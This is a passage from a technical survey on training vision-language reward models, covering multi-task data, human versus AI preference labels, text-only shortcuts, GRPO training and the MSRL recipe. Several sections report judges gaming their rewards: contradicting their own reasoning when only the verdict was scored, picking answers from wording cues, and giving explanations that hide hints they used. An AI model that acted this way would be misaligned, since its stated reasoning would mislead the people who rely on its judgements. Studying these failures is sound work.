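Adding a single task also helped. On VL-RewardBench, the image-understanding benchmark, the macro average rose from 46.8% with image understanding alone to 53.5% with image generation added, or 55.1% with video understanding added instead. All four tasks together raised it to 66.5%. Most of that 19.7-point gain came from hallucination pairs, where accuracy rose from 38.3% to 78.4%, while reasoning improved by only six points.

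Wang and colleagues use the "extra steps" row to argue that the gains don't come merely from more data. In that test, each single-task judge trained for as many steps as the joint judge by repeating its own samples. This rules out longer training as the explanation, but not more data, because the joint judge still saw several times as many different examples.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. A judge trained on 40,000 samples, 10,000 from each of four tasks, scored 58.1% on VL-RewardBench, while the judge trained on 50,000 samples of image understanding alone scored 47.4%. Replacing most of the image-understanding data with data from other visual tasks appears to have helped, even though the total was smaller. On video understanding and image generation, the mixed judge scored one to two points below the single-task judges, which had at least five times as much data for their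 task.

The mixture has to be reasonably balanced. When the team kept video generation at 10,000 samples and raised each of the other tasks to 30,000, accuracy on video generation fell from 71.5% to 69.8%. Raising video generation to 30,000 as well brought that accuracy to 72.9%.

*Omni-Reward* found much weaker effects. On questions about images, its judge scored 59.6% when trained only on image-question pairs and 60.2% when text, image generation and video generation data were added. Training only on generated images and videos lowered the score from the untrained model's 51.9% to 45.8%. In that experiment, joint training gave one judge several skills without making it much better at any of them. UnifiedReward's backbone started far below chance on VL-RewardBench, so part of its gain may have come from learning the basic skill of comparing answers, which training on any task would improve.

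### Human labels and AI labels

Of these datasets, *MM-RLHF* took the most human effort. It started with 10 million image, video and safety questions, grouped the images by similarity, and sampled from every group, which left about 30,000 varied questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers. More than 50 annotators then spent two months scoring the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranking them, and writing down their reasons. The rankings yielded over 120,000 preference pairs.

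Ties contain no ranking information, so the annotators changed some of the answers. If all the answers to a question were equally bad, an annotator wrote a correct one. If they were equally good, the annotator put a deliberate error into one of them.

This work is slow. Questions that called for a long answer took more than eight minutes each on average, so those 9,575 questions alone took roughly 1,300 hours. Lambert estimates that a human preference in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than one cent.

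*MM-RLHF* argues that the expense is justified because models miss small but important differences between good answers. GPT-4o agreed with the human ranking on 74% of the benchmark pairs drawn from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues later reported 58.2% for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, so the result depends heavily on the prompt. Neither figure shows how often a second annotator would have agreed with the first. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although on different tasks.

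An AI labeller does much better when the question is narrow. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked the claims in each answer separately instead of asking a model which of two answers was better overall. One model answered the same prompt several times, so that the answers would be alike in style. A language model split each answer into factual claims, such as "The jacket is red", and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. A vision-language model answered those questions from the image, and the answer with fewer rejected claims was preferred. *RLAIF-V* also balanced the lengths, so that preferred and rejected answers differed by less than one word on average.

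People agreed with 96.7% of the labels when the vision-language model judged single claims, but with only 66.7% when the same model judged whole answers. Agreement was 92.3% for an earlier dataset labelled by GPT-4V, a stronger model. Splitting up the task therefore mattered more than the strength of the labeller. The 96.7% figure covers only factual accuracy, not whether an answer is helpful or well explained.

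Video has been harder. *SafeSora* (2024) found low agreement between GPT-4o and crowdworkers on which generated videos were better, and agreement moved towards chance as the model saw more frames. It was lowest on qualities that depend on the order of events. GPT-4o is now old, and current models may do better.

Lambert describes AI preference labels as "low-noise and high-bias". Human mistakes vary from person to person and partly cancel out over many pairs. An AI labeller that mistakes one shade of yellow for red tends to do so every time, and a judge trained on its labels will learn the mistake.

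The two sources can also be combined. *MM-RLHF* had annotators write reasons that were accurate but short, then had GPT-4o expand them without adding new claims. A judge trained only to score pairs was 75% accurate on the dataset's benchmark. Training it to write the original reasons before scoring raised accuracy to 79%, and using the expanded reasons instead raised it to 85%.

### Preferences stated in words

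A preference pair normally records which answer won but not the criterion used to judge it. *Omni-Reward* supplements 248,000 ordinary training pairs with 69,000 that include a written criterion, such as a request for the more concise answer. GPT-4o wrote each criterion to favour one of the two answers, and three other models checked that the label followed from it.

The team tested the judge on 3,725 pairs for which people had written the criteria. It scored 65.4% with the full training data and 58.7% without the 69,000 special pairs. Most of the loss was on text tasks, where accuracy fell from 75.3% to 54.9%, and on questions about images, where it fell from 60.2% to 49.8%. Accuracy on generated images hardly changed. Removing the pairs also made the training set about a fifth smaller, but a general shortage of data would probably have lowered accuracy more evenly across tasks.

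Written criteria may also teach a judge not to rely on answer length. If one criterion favours the longer answer and another favours the shorter, length alone no longer predicts the label, so the judge has to use the instruction.

### Guessing the label without the image

A judge can do well on a multimodal dataset without using the pictures. Suppose a dataset's builders made every bad answer by adding false details to a good one. In the kayaker example, the bad answers might all end with an extra remark about cold water. A judge could then get nearly every training label right by marking down answers with extra remarks, without learning to check the colour of a jacket against the picture.

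In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar judge on InternVL2-8B for each of three image datasets: VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They then tested each judge on held-out pairs from all three. The judges averaged 91.4% on pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

The team then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on pairs from the same dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average, and a judge trained on POVID without images still scored 99.5%. POVID's builders made its bad answers by inserting false statements into good ones, and these statements often described things the question hadn't asked about. With images, the POVID judge scored 100% on its own dataset but as low as 47.8% on another.

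Length explains only a small part of this. When the team balanced each test set so that the better answer was longer exactly half the time, the text-only judges lost little accuracy. They were relying on subtler features of the wording, which are harder to find and filter out.

Li and colleagues also tested whether judges that see the images rely on these cues. They split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that a text-only judge got right and those it got wrong. Judges that saw the images were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because pairs that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for another. But if a judge based its decisions mainly on the image, its accuracy shouldn't depend so much on whether the text alone reveals the answer.

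Their remedy is to train two judges side by side, one with images and one without, and to use the text-only judge to decide how much each pair should count:

weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

Here L_text is the text-only judge's Bradley–Terry loss on the pair, and L_image is the loss of the judge that also receives the image. Suppose L_image is 0.37. If the wording reveals the label, L_text might be 0.05, and the pair gets a weight of 0.12. If the wording suggests the wrong answer, L_text might be 1.5, and the weight rises to 0.80. The second pair counts almost seven times as much as the first. The developer discards the text-only judge after training, so the final judge needs no extra compute to run.

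This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters improved by 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. The approach needs no new labels, and nobody has to identify the shortcuts beforehand.

Reweighting also made the judges more useful for Best-of-N. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, the judge chose one, and GPT-4o graded it. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the model scored 43.4 without selection. An ordinary judge trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. The reweighted judge beat the ordinary one across all three training datasets and all three tests, by margins ranging from slight to about 6.5 points.

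One drawback of reweighting is that it also reduces the influence of pairs with legitimate text cues. For example, a judge can often recognise an arithmetic slip or an evasive reply without the picture. Text-only datasets did well in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that such cues are worth learning. Because those datasets can teach a judge to compare answers on their merits, image pairs are most useful where the label depends on the picture.

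## Training judges to reason before they decide

A generative judge can describe an image in writing and check each answer against that description before it chooses. Preference pairs are hard to use for teaching this because they record which answer won but not the reasoning behind the choice. Most recipes therefore train the judge in two steps. The judge first learns to imitate written judgements, usually from a stronger model. It then writes its own, and reinforcement learning rewards those whose verdict matches the preference label.

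### Rewarding the verdict

The imitation step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A training text for the kayaker photograph might read, "The jacket is yellow. One answer calls it yellow and the other calls it red, so the first answer is better." The judge learns from thousands of such texts what a comparison looks like and how to state its choice.

In the reinforcement step, the judge is the model being trained, and a simple rule scores its output. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair. Each one earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, usually with a small bonus for following the required format. Suppose GRPO samples eight judgements and six have the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433, so the advantages are:

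Right verdict: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58

Wrong verdict: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73

The update makes the six right judgements somewhat more likely and the two wrong ones much less likely. If only one of the eight were right, it would get an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success on a hard pair has a strong influence. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Developers therefore try to use this step only for pairs that the judge gets right some of the time.

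GRPO gives every word of a judgement the same advantage. A judgement that misreads the jacket but happens to pick the right answer gets the same +0.58 as one that reads it correctly.

### Keeping the training stable

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2025) applied the recipe to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about 200,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o wrote the judgements for the first step, with up to three attempts per pair. For reinforcement learning, the team kept only the pairs on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts or never matched the label. These pairs are harder, but probably also more often mislabelled, since a good judge will repeatedly fail to match a wrong label.

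With Reinforce++, an existing variant of PPO, training collapsed at around step 150 and the judge produced garbled text. The team blamed two numerical problems. One involves the ratio between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that generated it. PPO limits this ratio, but the limit doesn't work when the ratio is large and the advantage is negative. If a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, the ratio is e^9.9, or about 19,930. With an advantage of −1, that token contributes a loss of about 19,930, while a typical token contributes about 1. R1-Reward's training caps the ratio at 1,000 before the rest of the calculation.

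The other problem comes from standardising advantages over a whole batch. If 255 of 256 verdicts are right, the single wrong one gets an advantage of about −16. To keep training stable, the team sets any advantage beyond ±3 to zero. With simple right-or-wrong rewards, this would discard the training signal from every wrong verdict once more than 90% of a batch was right.

The judge also learned to contradict itself. It would write that the second answer was better and then choose the first, because only the verdict earned a reward. The team had another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B check whether the reasoning and the verdict agreed, and changed the reward to:

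result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 0 or 1. For correctly formatted output, the reward is 2 if the verdict is right and the reasoning supports it, 1.5 if the verdict is right but the reasoning doesn't support it, and 0.5 if the verdict is wrong. The judge therefore gains nothing by arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

On VL-RewardBench, overall accuracy was 64.8% after the supervised step and 71.9% after reinforcement learning. Removing the cap on the ratio lowered the final accuracy to 67.4%, and removing the advantage filter lowered it to 69.0%. A majority vote over 15 judgements of each pair raised the full version's accuracy to 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 judgements was right on nearly every pair, which they see as a sign that the model could classify every pair correctly, though random guessing would also be right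 at least once in 15 tries on 99.997% of pairs.

### Where the written judgements come from

In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a judge without preference labels from people or a stronger model. They took answers from existing training sets for vision-language models and treated each as the best available. A vision-language model then wrote worse versions by adding a plausible flaw, such as a misread detail, a missing fact or a faulty calculation. The original answers only had to be better than the altered ones.

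The judge sees two to four candidates in random order and picks one, as in a multiple-choice test. A rule can still check the verdict, and a random guess is right only 25% of the time with four candidates, compared with 50% with two.

The team found that vision-language models didn't produce reliable long reasoning, so they generated the written judgements with a text-only reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This model couldn't process images and worked from written descriptions instead. Because a description might omit the decisive detail, the prompt also included a hint about the correct choice. Another model then removed any mention of the hint and changed references to "the image description" into references to the image. The judge therefore learned from texts that appear to examine a picture but were written from a description and a hint. Such texts can teach a judge how to compare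 answers carefully, but they may also teach it to justify a verdict it has already reached.

After this step, the judge sometimes repeated itself or never finished. The team gave zero reward to any judgement longer than 1,024 tokens, after which accuracy and formatting both improved steadily. The final 7B judge scored 75.5% overall on VL-RewardBench, compared with 70.3% after supervised training alone and 72.7% after reinforcement learning alone. On the benchmark's reasoning pairs, it scored 61.4%, compared with 56.6% after either step alone. Using the judge for Best-of-N selection among four answers raised a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model's score on MM-Vet from 52.3 to 60.0.

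The amount of data this took is unclear, because the paper gives about 3,000 written judgements and 5,000 reinforcement questions in one place, and 31,703 and 52,080 in another. The deliberate flaws may leave cues in the wording, as POVID's did, and only a test without images could show how much the judge relies on those cues.

A judge can write most of its own training texts once it knows the format. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) taught UnifiedReward the format with only 5,000 GPT-4o judgements of generated images. The judge then wrote its own judgements for a much larger set of image and video pairs. The team trained it on the judgements with correct verdicts (rejection sampling) and used GRPO on the pairs it had got wrong.

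The small first step lowered overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 67.5% to 66.9%. Rejection sampling then raised it to 72.1%, and GRPO raised it to 73.8%. The finished judge, UnifiedReward-Think, also improved from 77.2% to 82.3% on generated videos in GenAI-Bench, even though GPT-4o had written no judgements about video. Other methods use search to produce the written judgements or, like MSRL, run the reinforcement step on text before images.

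### How much the reasoning adds

A judge that improves under this recipe may have gained from the reasoning, from reinforcement learning or from more training. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by applying GRPO to UnifiedReward but having it output only a verdict. Its accuracy reached 69.0%, compared with 73.8% for UnifiedReward-Think. That run also skipped rejection sampling, so the whole difference can't be attributed to reasoning.

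The fully trained UnifiedReward-Think still scored 73.1% when it gave verdicts without writing out its reasoning. On generated videos it scored 81.6%, only 0.7 points lower than with reasoning. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising the reasoning during training, and little from writing it out for each new pair. If other judges behave the same way, developers could train them to reason and then run them without written reasoning, using much less compute.

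In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues compared several types of judge trained on the same preference pairs. GPT-4o supplied written judgements for the types that needed them.

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety column | Coding column | VL-RewardBench macro | Mean of the two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.5 | 42.9 | 49.3 | 75.6 | 70.0 |
| Verdict only, untrained | 64.4 | 77.6 | 59.6 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
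| Verdict only, supervised | 69.3 | 75.3 | 55.5 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Reasoning, supervised | 72.5 | 95.7 | 57.4 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Reasoning, supervised and reinforcement (R1-Reward) | 82.2 | 99.6 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 76.8 |

R1-Reward beats the scalar model by 17.7 points on Multimodal RewardBench but trails it by 4.2 on VL-RewardBench. Safety and coding account for about 70% of its lead on Multimodal RewardBench. Its average lead across the two benchmarks is 6.8 points, but this falls to 3.5 without the safety questions, which all have the same right answer.

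The 30-point lead on coding is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the vision-language model's existing knowledge, and expect a scalar model to catch up with suitable training data. Reasoning alone wasn't enough for the model to use that knowledge, since the coding score was only 57.4 before reinforcement learning. On VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward was better at spotting hallucinations (85.7 to 78.4) but about 15 points worse on general requests.

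After supervised training alone, the reasoning judge had a lower mean score than the judge that output only a verdict. Its mean was higher than the verdict-only judge's after reinforcement learning, but the verdict-only judge never had that training, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning or reinforcement learning made the difference.

The apparent benefit of reasoning also depends heavily on the strength of the scalar baseline. In the original R1-Reward experiments, a scalar model with a two-layer head scored 56.4% overall on VL-RewardBench. In the *BaseReward* experiments, a model with the same backbone and collection of pairs, also with a two-layer head, reached 76.5%. The earlier comparison therefore probably made reasoning look much more valuable than it was.

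### New tasks and formats

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger on types of questions that a judge wasn't trained on. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B on six datasets of questions about single images, such as whether a picture matches its caption, is safe or looks natural. Their judge, MT-RL-Judge, learns all six tasks together through GRPO and writes its reasoning before it answers.

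The team then tested it on MJ-Bench, where a judge chooses between two images. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives the two answers equal weight regardless of how common each is.

| Training | Average of the six tasks | Two images: caption match | Two images: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Supervised, all tasks together | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement, one judge per task | 79.9 | – | – |
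| Reinforcement, all tasks together (MT-RL-Judge) | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

The three training methods were nearly tied on the familiar tasks. MT-RL-Judge was best on only two of the six, and it scored 85.2 on unsafe images, compared with 89.5 for the supervised judge. Its advantage on these tasks is that one model handles all six, instead of a separate model for each.

The results on pairs of images differ far more. Supervised training made the judge worse than the untrained model on both tasks, while MT-RL-Judge improved by nine points on safety and by about one on caption matching. The supervised judge seems to have learned to output labels without reasoning, so its fall to 49.4 may reflect trouble with the new question format more than a lost ability to judge safety. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, but it shows that two judges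 with the same average on familiar tasks can differ by more than 30 points when the format changes.

### Answer order and computing cost

A judge that reads both answers together can be swayed by their order, unlike a scalar model that scores each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues report that R1-Reward is highly sensitive to the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt, even though its training data was balanced so that the preferred answer appeared in each position half the time. Balancing stops a judge from gaining by always choosing the first answer, but the judge can still lean towards that position when two answers are close. Pi and colleagues found that shuffling the candidates during training was essential, but shuffling doesn't guarantee the same verdict in every order.

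A more direct remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time, each answer gets 70% in one order and 30% in the other, for an average of 50%. This removes the bias toward either position but requires twice as many judgments.

Zhang and colleagues used R1-Reward to train a policy with eight responses per prompt, comparing every response with every other in both orders. This took 8 × 7 = 56 judgements per prompt, whereas a scalar model would need eight passes. Much of the training time was spent waiting for scores. A majority vote over 15 judgements per comparison would raise the 56 judgements to 840.

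Picking a single winner takes less computation. A knockout among eight responses needs seven comparisons, or three if the judge can compare four candidates at a time, as MR. Judge can. A single winner is enough for Best-of-N, but GRPO needs a score for every response. Asking a trained judge for only its verdict, as in the test of UnifiedReward-Think, would shorten each judgement but not reduce the number of judgements. For frequent scoring during training, the scalar model is more practical unless the reasoning judge is clearly more accurate on the task.

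### When the judge misreads the image

If a judge mistakes a yellow jacket for a red one, longer reasoning may only make its argument for the wrong answer more persuasive. The results for Gemini 4 Carbon support this worry, since more reasoning effort helped it far less on visual questions than on mathematical ones.

But Park and colleagues found that judges often identify a detail correctly and then fail to use it. Reasoning could help with this because it makes the judge state the colour and compare it with each answer. The benchmark results fit this explanation. In R1-Reward's reinforcement step, accuracy rose by 13.4 points on hallucination pairs and by four to five points on the other categories. UnifiedReward-Think scored 14.6 points higher than its starting model on hallucination pairs, and less than two points higher on each of the other categories. But some of R1-Reward's gain may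 come from memory, because its training pairs include samples from RLAIF-V, which overlaps with this benchmark.

A judge can also collect visual evidence before it compares the answers. *MJ1* (2026) found that structured grounding, which ties the judgement to what is in the image, improved accuracy even without training. Its training also rewards reasoning that is consistent with the visual evidence.

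Some judges check their work. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, R1-Reward makes a mistake while reading a bar chart, looks again and corrects its calculation. A few selected examples can't show how often this happens. Rechecking also can't recover a detail that the vision encoder never passed on.

### Does the written reasoning drive the verdict?

R1-Reward's consistency check tests whether the verdict agrees with the text before it. Such checks seem to work. In a small human study, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that both people and a language model could reliably tell whether an answer matched the reasoning given for it. But agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning led to the verdict. A judge might choose the red-jacket answer for its length and then write a paragraph praising its accuracy. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes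 earlier experiments in which language models used hidden hints to answer questions but didn't mention them in their explanations.

Rewarding only the verdict may encourage this, because a judge choosing between two answers can be right by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared text judges' critiques with critiques that people had written for the same pairs. Right verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B judge trained to reason. The mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems, where flawed reasoning seldom produces the right answer. If a judge guesses on a pair and four of its eight verdicts are right, GRPO gives the right judgements +1 and the wrong ones −1, although their reasoning may be equally poor.

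*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measured how a text judge's reasons changed during training. It split human explanations into separate points and measured the share that the judge also found. Training on verdicts alone lowered that share from 25% to 21%. Statements that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% of the judge's reasons to 62%. The judge did less of the laborious checking and kept whatever reasoning was enough to get the verdict right.

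The study then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons matched the human ones. The share of human points rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. For a judge with 30 billion parameters, average accuracy on two text benchmarks rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Wang and colleagues also got better judges by adding a reward for agreement with human critiques. To avoid collecting a critique for every pair, they trained a second model to predict that reward.

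These experiments used text judges, and even when a judge's reasons match a person's, they may not have caused the verdict. The closest multimodal evidence is that UnifiedReward-Think lost less than one point when it answered without reasoning, so it could apparently judge most pairs equally well without the text. The text might still change the verdict when the judge does write it. One could test this by editing a judge's reasoning partway through, changing the jacket from yellow to red, and checking whether the verdict changes too.

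## Learning to judge from text before images

Using reinforcement learning to teach a judge to reason requires labelled preference pairs, and pairs with images are scarce. Text-only pairs are plentiful, and one public collection has about a million. A judge could therefore learn to compare answers using text pairs and then apply that skill to images. Scalar judges trained only on text pairs do this to some extent, but the training hardly improves their ability to check an answer against an image. The most complete method, MSRL, therefore trains first on text, then on captions, and finally on images.

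### Early tests of the idea

In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a scalar judge in three phases, first on text pairs, then on image pairs with captions in place of the pictures, and finally on pairs with real pictures. The captions were meant to bridge a "task gap", because questions about a scene differ from ordinary text requests even when the scene is described in words. For the first two phases, they kept the examples whose gradients were closest to those of the next phase's data. With this selection, 20,000 text pairs worked better than 40,000.

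The team then used the judge to pick the best of eight answers from the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open questions about images, the model scored 66.7 without a judge, 73.6 with a judge trained only on image pairs, and 82.0 with RoVRM. Leaving out the text phase lowered RoVRM's score to 71.3, and leaving out the captions lowered it to 78.0. After text training, 5,000 image pairs were enough to match the judge trained only on 83,000 image pairs. With no image pairs, the results were worse, especially when the judge's scores were used in reinforcement learning.

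In *Flex-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a multimodal judge without images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 judgements that a text-only judge had written about text answers, keeping long judgements whose ratings matched GPT-4o's. Training took about 90 minutes on two GPUs and raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 36.3% to 48.6%. LLaVA-Critic, trained on 113,000 examples with images, scored 43.7%.

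The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Skywork-VL Reward reports 48.0% for the same untrained model with a different prompt. The 1,000 judgements may mainly have taught the model to handle Flex-Judge's prompt. When Ko and colleagues added more text judgements, the model got better at judging text but worse at judging images.

Another approach merges existing models without further training. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines a vision-language model with a text reward model, both trained from Llama-3.1-8B. The method combines the changes that training made to each model's weights, and keeps the vision-language model's vision encoder and the reward model's reward head.

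The best merged judge scored 59.7% overall on VL-RewardBench, compared with 42.9% for the vision-language model alone and 38.9% for the text reward model, which received no images. Giving the text model captions raised its score only to 43.8%. The merged judge was using the images, since its score fell to 44.5% without them.

### MSRL stage by stage

MSRL comes from the same group as RoVRM and appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It trains a generative judge, built on InternVL3.5, that reasons before giving a verdict.

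| Stage | Training data | Method | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 40,000 written judgements | Imitation | Text |
| Text | 400,000 preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Text |
| Captions | About 20,000 preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Captions in place of images and videos |
| Distillation | Judgements by the caption-trained judge | Imitation | Images and videos |
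| Multimodal | About 20,000 preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Images and videos |

The 400,000 text pairs came with machine-written reasoning, but Wang and colleagues used only the preference labels because they had found that imitating reasoning on a large scale generalised less well than reinforcement learning. For each pair, the judge writes eight judgements, and GRPO compares their rewards. A judgement gets 1 point for the right format and 1 point for the right verdict.

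The team froze the vision encoder and the projector during the text stages. Text pairs contain no images, so these parts had nothing to learn from them anyway. Even with these parts frozen, the language model can still get worse at using their output, which may have happened when Flex-Judge was trained on more text. MSRL's reinforcement learning may reduce this risk because the judge learns from text it wrote itself. Ko and colleagues likewise found that training on text close to the model's own style helped prevent forgetting.

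The kayaker pair can't appear in the text stage, because "What is the attire of the kayaker?" has no answer without the photograph. The judge instead practises on text questions, for example by comparing two answers about a passage that mentions a yellow jacket.

In the caption stage, GPT-5 describes the photograph, perhaps as "A kayaker in a yellow jacket paddles through rough water." The judge reads this caption with the question and the two answers. It must first label the task as image understanding, image generation, video understanding or video generation, and it earns an extra 0.2 for the correct label. A well-formatted judgement with the correct label earns 2.2 if it prefers "Yellow" and 1.2 if it prefers the red jacket. Once all eight judgements label the task correctly, GRPO cancels the bonus by subtracting the group mean, so the bonus matters mainly early in training. To keep the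 judge from forgetting what it learned in the text stage, the team mixed in one old text pair for every five caption pairs.

Distillation transfers the skill to images. The caption-trained judge writes several judgements of the kayaker pair, say eight, of which six prefer "Yellow". The majority verdict becomes the label, and the team discards the two judgements that disagree, along with any in the wrong format. From the rest, it keeps the one in which the judge was most confident. The judge then sees the photograph without the caption and learns to write both GPT-5's caption and the selected judgement. This step doesn't use the human label, so if most of the eight judgements are wrong, the judge is trained on a wrong one.

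In the multimodal stage, the judge sees the photograph, writes its own caption, compares the answers and gives a verdict, which is scored against the human label. Training now also updates the vision encoder and the projector. The caption is not scored, so the judge still receives the full reward if it writes a wrong caption but reaches the right verdict.

### Results with and without each stage

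Wang and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter judge with a generative baseline that used the same backbone and multimodal preference data. They also removed one part of the recipe at a time. The table gives percent accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| Full MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
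| Without the supervised start and text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without the caption stage | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without the multimodal stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Text training matters most. Without it, the other stages together beat the baseline by only 2.2 points. Removing any other part lowers the score by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Each macro average has a sampling error of nearly three points either way, so the drop from removing the captions could be due to chance.

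About two-thirds of the 9.3-point gain comes from the general category, the smallest of the three. If every pair counts equally, the gain is about 6.4 points. It's unclear which abilities MSRL improves. Accuracy on hallucination pairs rose by only 3.7 points, which might suggest that the judge got better at comparing answers but not at perceiving images. The 4-billion-parameter version showed the opposite pattern, gaining 15.1 points on hallucination pairs and 5.8 on general ones.

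Wang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and MSRL beat the baselines at every size. They write that larger models benefit more from the text stage, but their detailed scores for two of the sizes don't show this. The macro average rose by 9.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 9.3 at 8 billion. Across tests of generated images, generated videos and video understanding, the average gain was 6.4 points at both sizes. MSRL also improved substantially with only 5,000 pairs in the multimodal stage.

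Wang and colleagues give different figures for their main gain, on VL-RewardBench, in two versions of the paper. The score rises from 66.6% to 75.9% in the full paper, but from 68.5% to 74.8% in the abstract on the conference website, a gain three points smaller.

### Problems with the comparisons

Removing the text stage caused the largest loss in the table, 7.1 points. This removed both the 400,000 text pairs used for reinforcement learning and the 40,000 written judgements that trained the judge to reason and format its output. Some of the loss may come from starting reinforcement learning without training on those judgements, rather than from losing the text pairs. A run that kept the supervised training but skipped reinforcement learning on text would separate the two effects.

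Unlike MSRL, the baseline was trained to give verdicts without written reasoning, because Wang and colleagues' multimodal pairs came with none. MSRL's advantage therefore combines the effects of text data, reasoning, reinforcement learning and far more computation.

MSRL needs no extra multimodal preference labels, but during distillation the judge learns to describe images from captions written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. Some of the gain may therefore also come from GPT-5's vision. Repeating the distillation with captions written by InternVL3.5 itself would show how much.

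The finished judge apparently gets little more from VL-RewardBench's images than an earlier version got from GPT-5's captions of them. The team replaced the images with these captions and tried different mixtures of caption and text pairs in the caption stage. Accuracy was 75.5% with four caption pairs for each text pair, 74.6% with captions alone and 73.8% with equal numbers. The finished judge scored 75.9% with real images, although the two tests may average their results differently. The differences between mixtures are too small and irregular to show that replaying old data prevents forgetting.

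MSRL's reported lead over R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench probably comes from an error in the results table. Wang and colleagues report averages of 80.5 for MSRL and 80.0 for R1-Reward, but R1-Reward's average includes a score of 58.8 in a column called "Other", which averages the general and reasoning categories. R1-Reward's published scores in those categories average about 78.6 (77.5, 74.0, 83.1 and 79.6). Averaging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores in the same way does reproduce its entry in the column, so the 58.8 is probably a mistake. Correcting it raises R1-Reward's average to about 84.9, well above MSRL's 80.5 and the 81.3 that MSRL reaches by voting over 16 judgements.

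MSRL's average on this benchmark rose 4.3 points over its own baseline, but 3.0 of those points came from the safety column, where every question has the same right answer, so this gain is also less impressive than it looks. The "Other" score fell from 65.7 to 64.2. On VL-RewardBench, MSRL beats R1-Reward's macro average of 71.4, but the comparison leaves out BaseReward, which scored 80.9 after training on far more preference pairs, some from a dataset that overlaps with the benchmark.

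### What text cannot teach

A text pair can teach a judge to penalise an answer that gets a jacket's colour wrong, but not how to find the jacket in a photograph. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested this limit on models that answer questions about images. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with reinforcement learning, using either the real diagram, a text description, no image or a plain grey canvas. On test problems with real diagrams, accuracy started at 17.5% and rose by 23.8 points after training with diagrams, 17.1 with descriptions, 13.7 with no image and 12.5 with grey canvases. A model can therefore improve a lot on a visual benchmark without learning anything from images.

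The team then built a task that requires the model to use the image. Each image is a plot of labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. In a second version of the plot, that point moves sideways, which changes the answer but not the question. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on plots more crowded than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In shorter runs of 30 steps, accuracy rose by about 32 percentage points with real images and essentially zero with grey canvases. When the team kept the images but added captions from which the model could work out the answer, the gain fell to 12 percentage points, although the model earned almost the maximum reward for correct answers during training.

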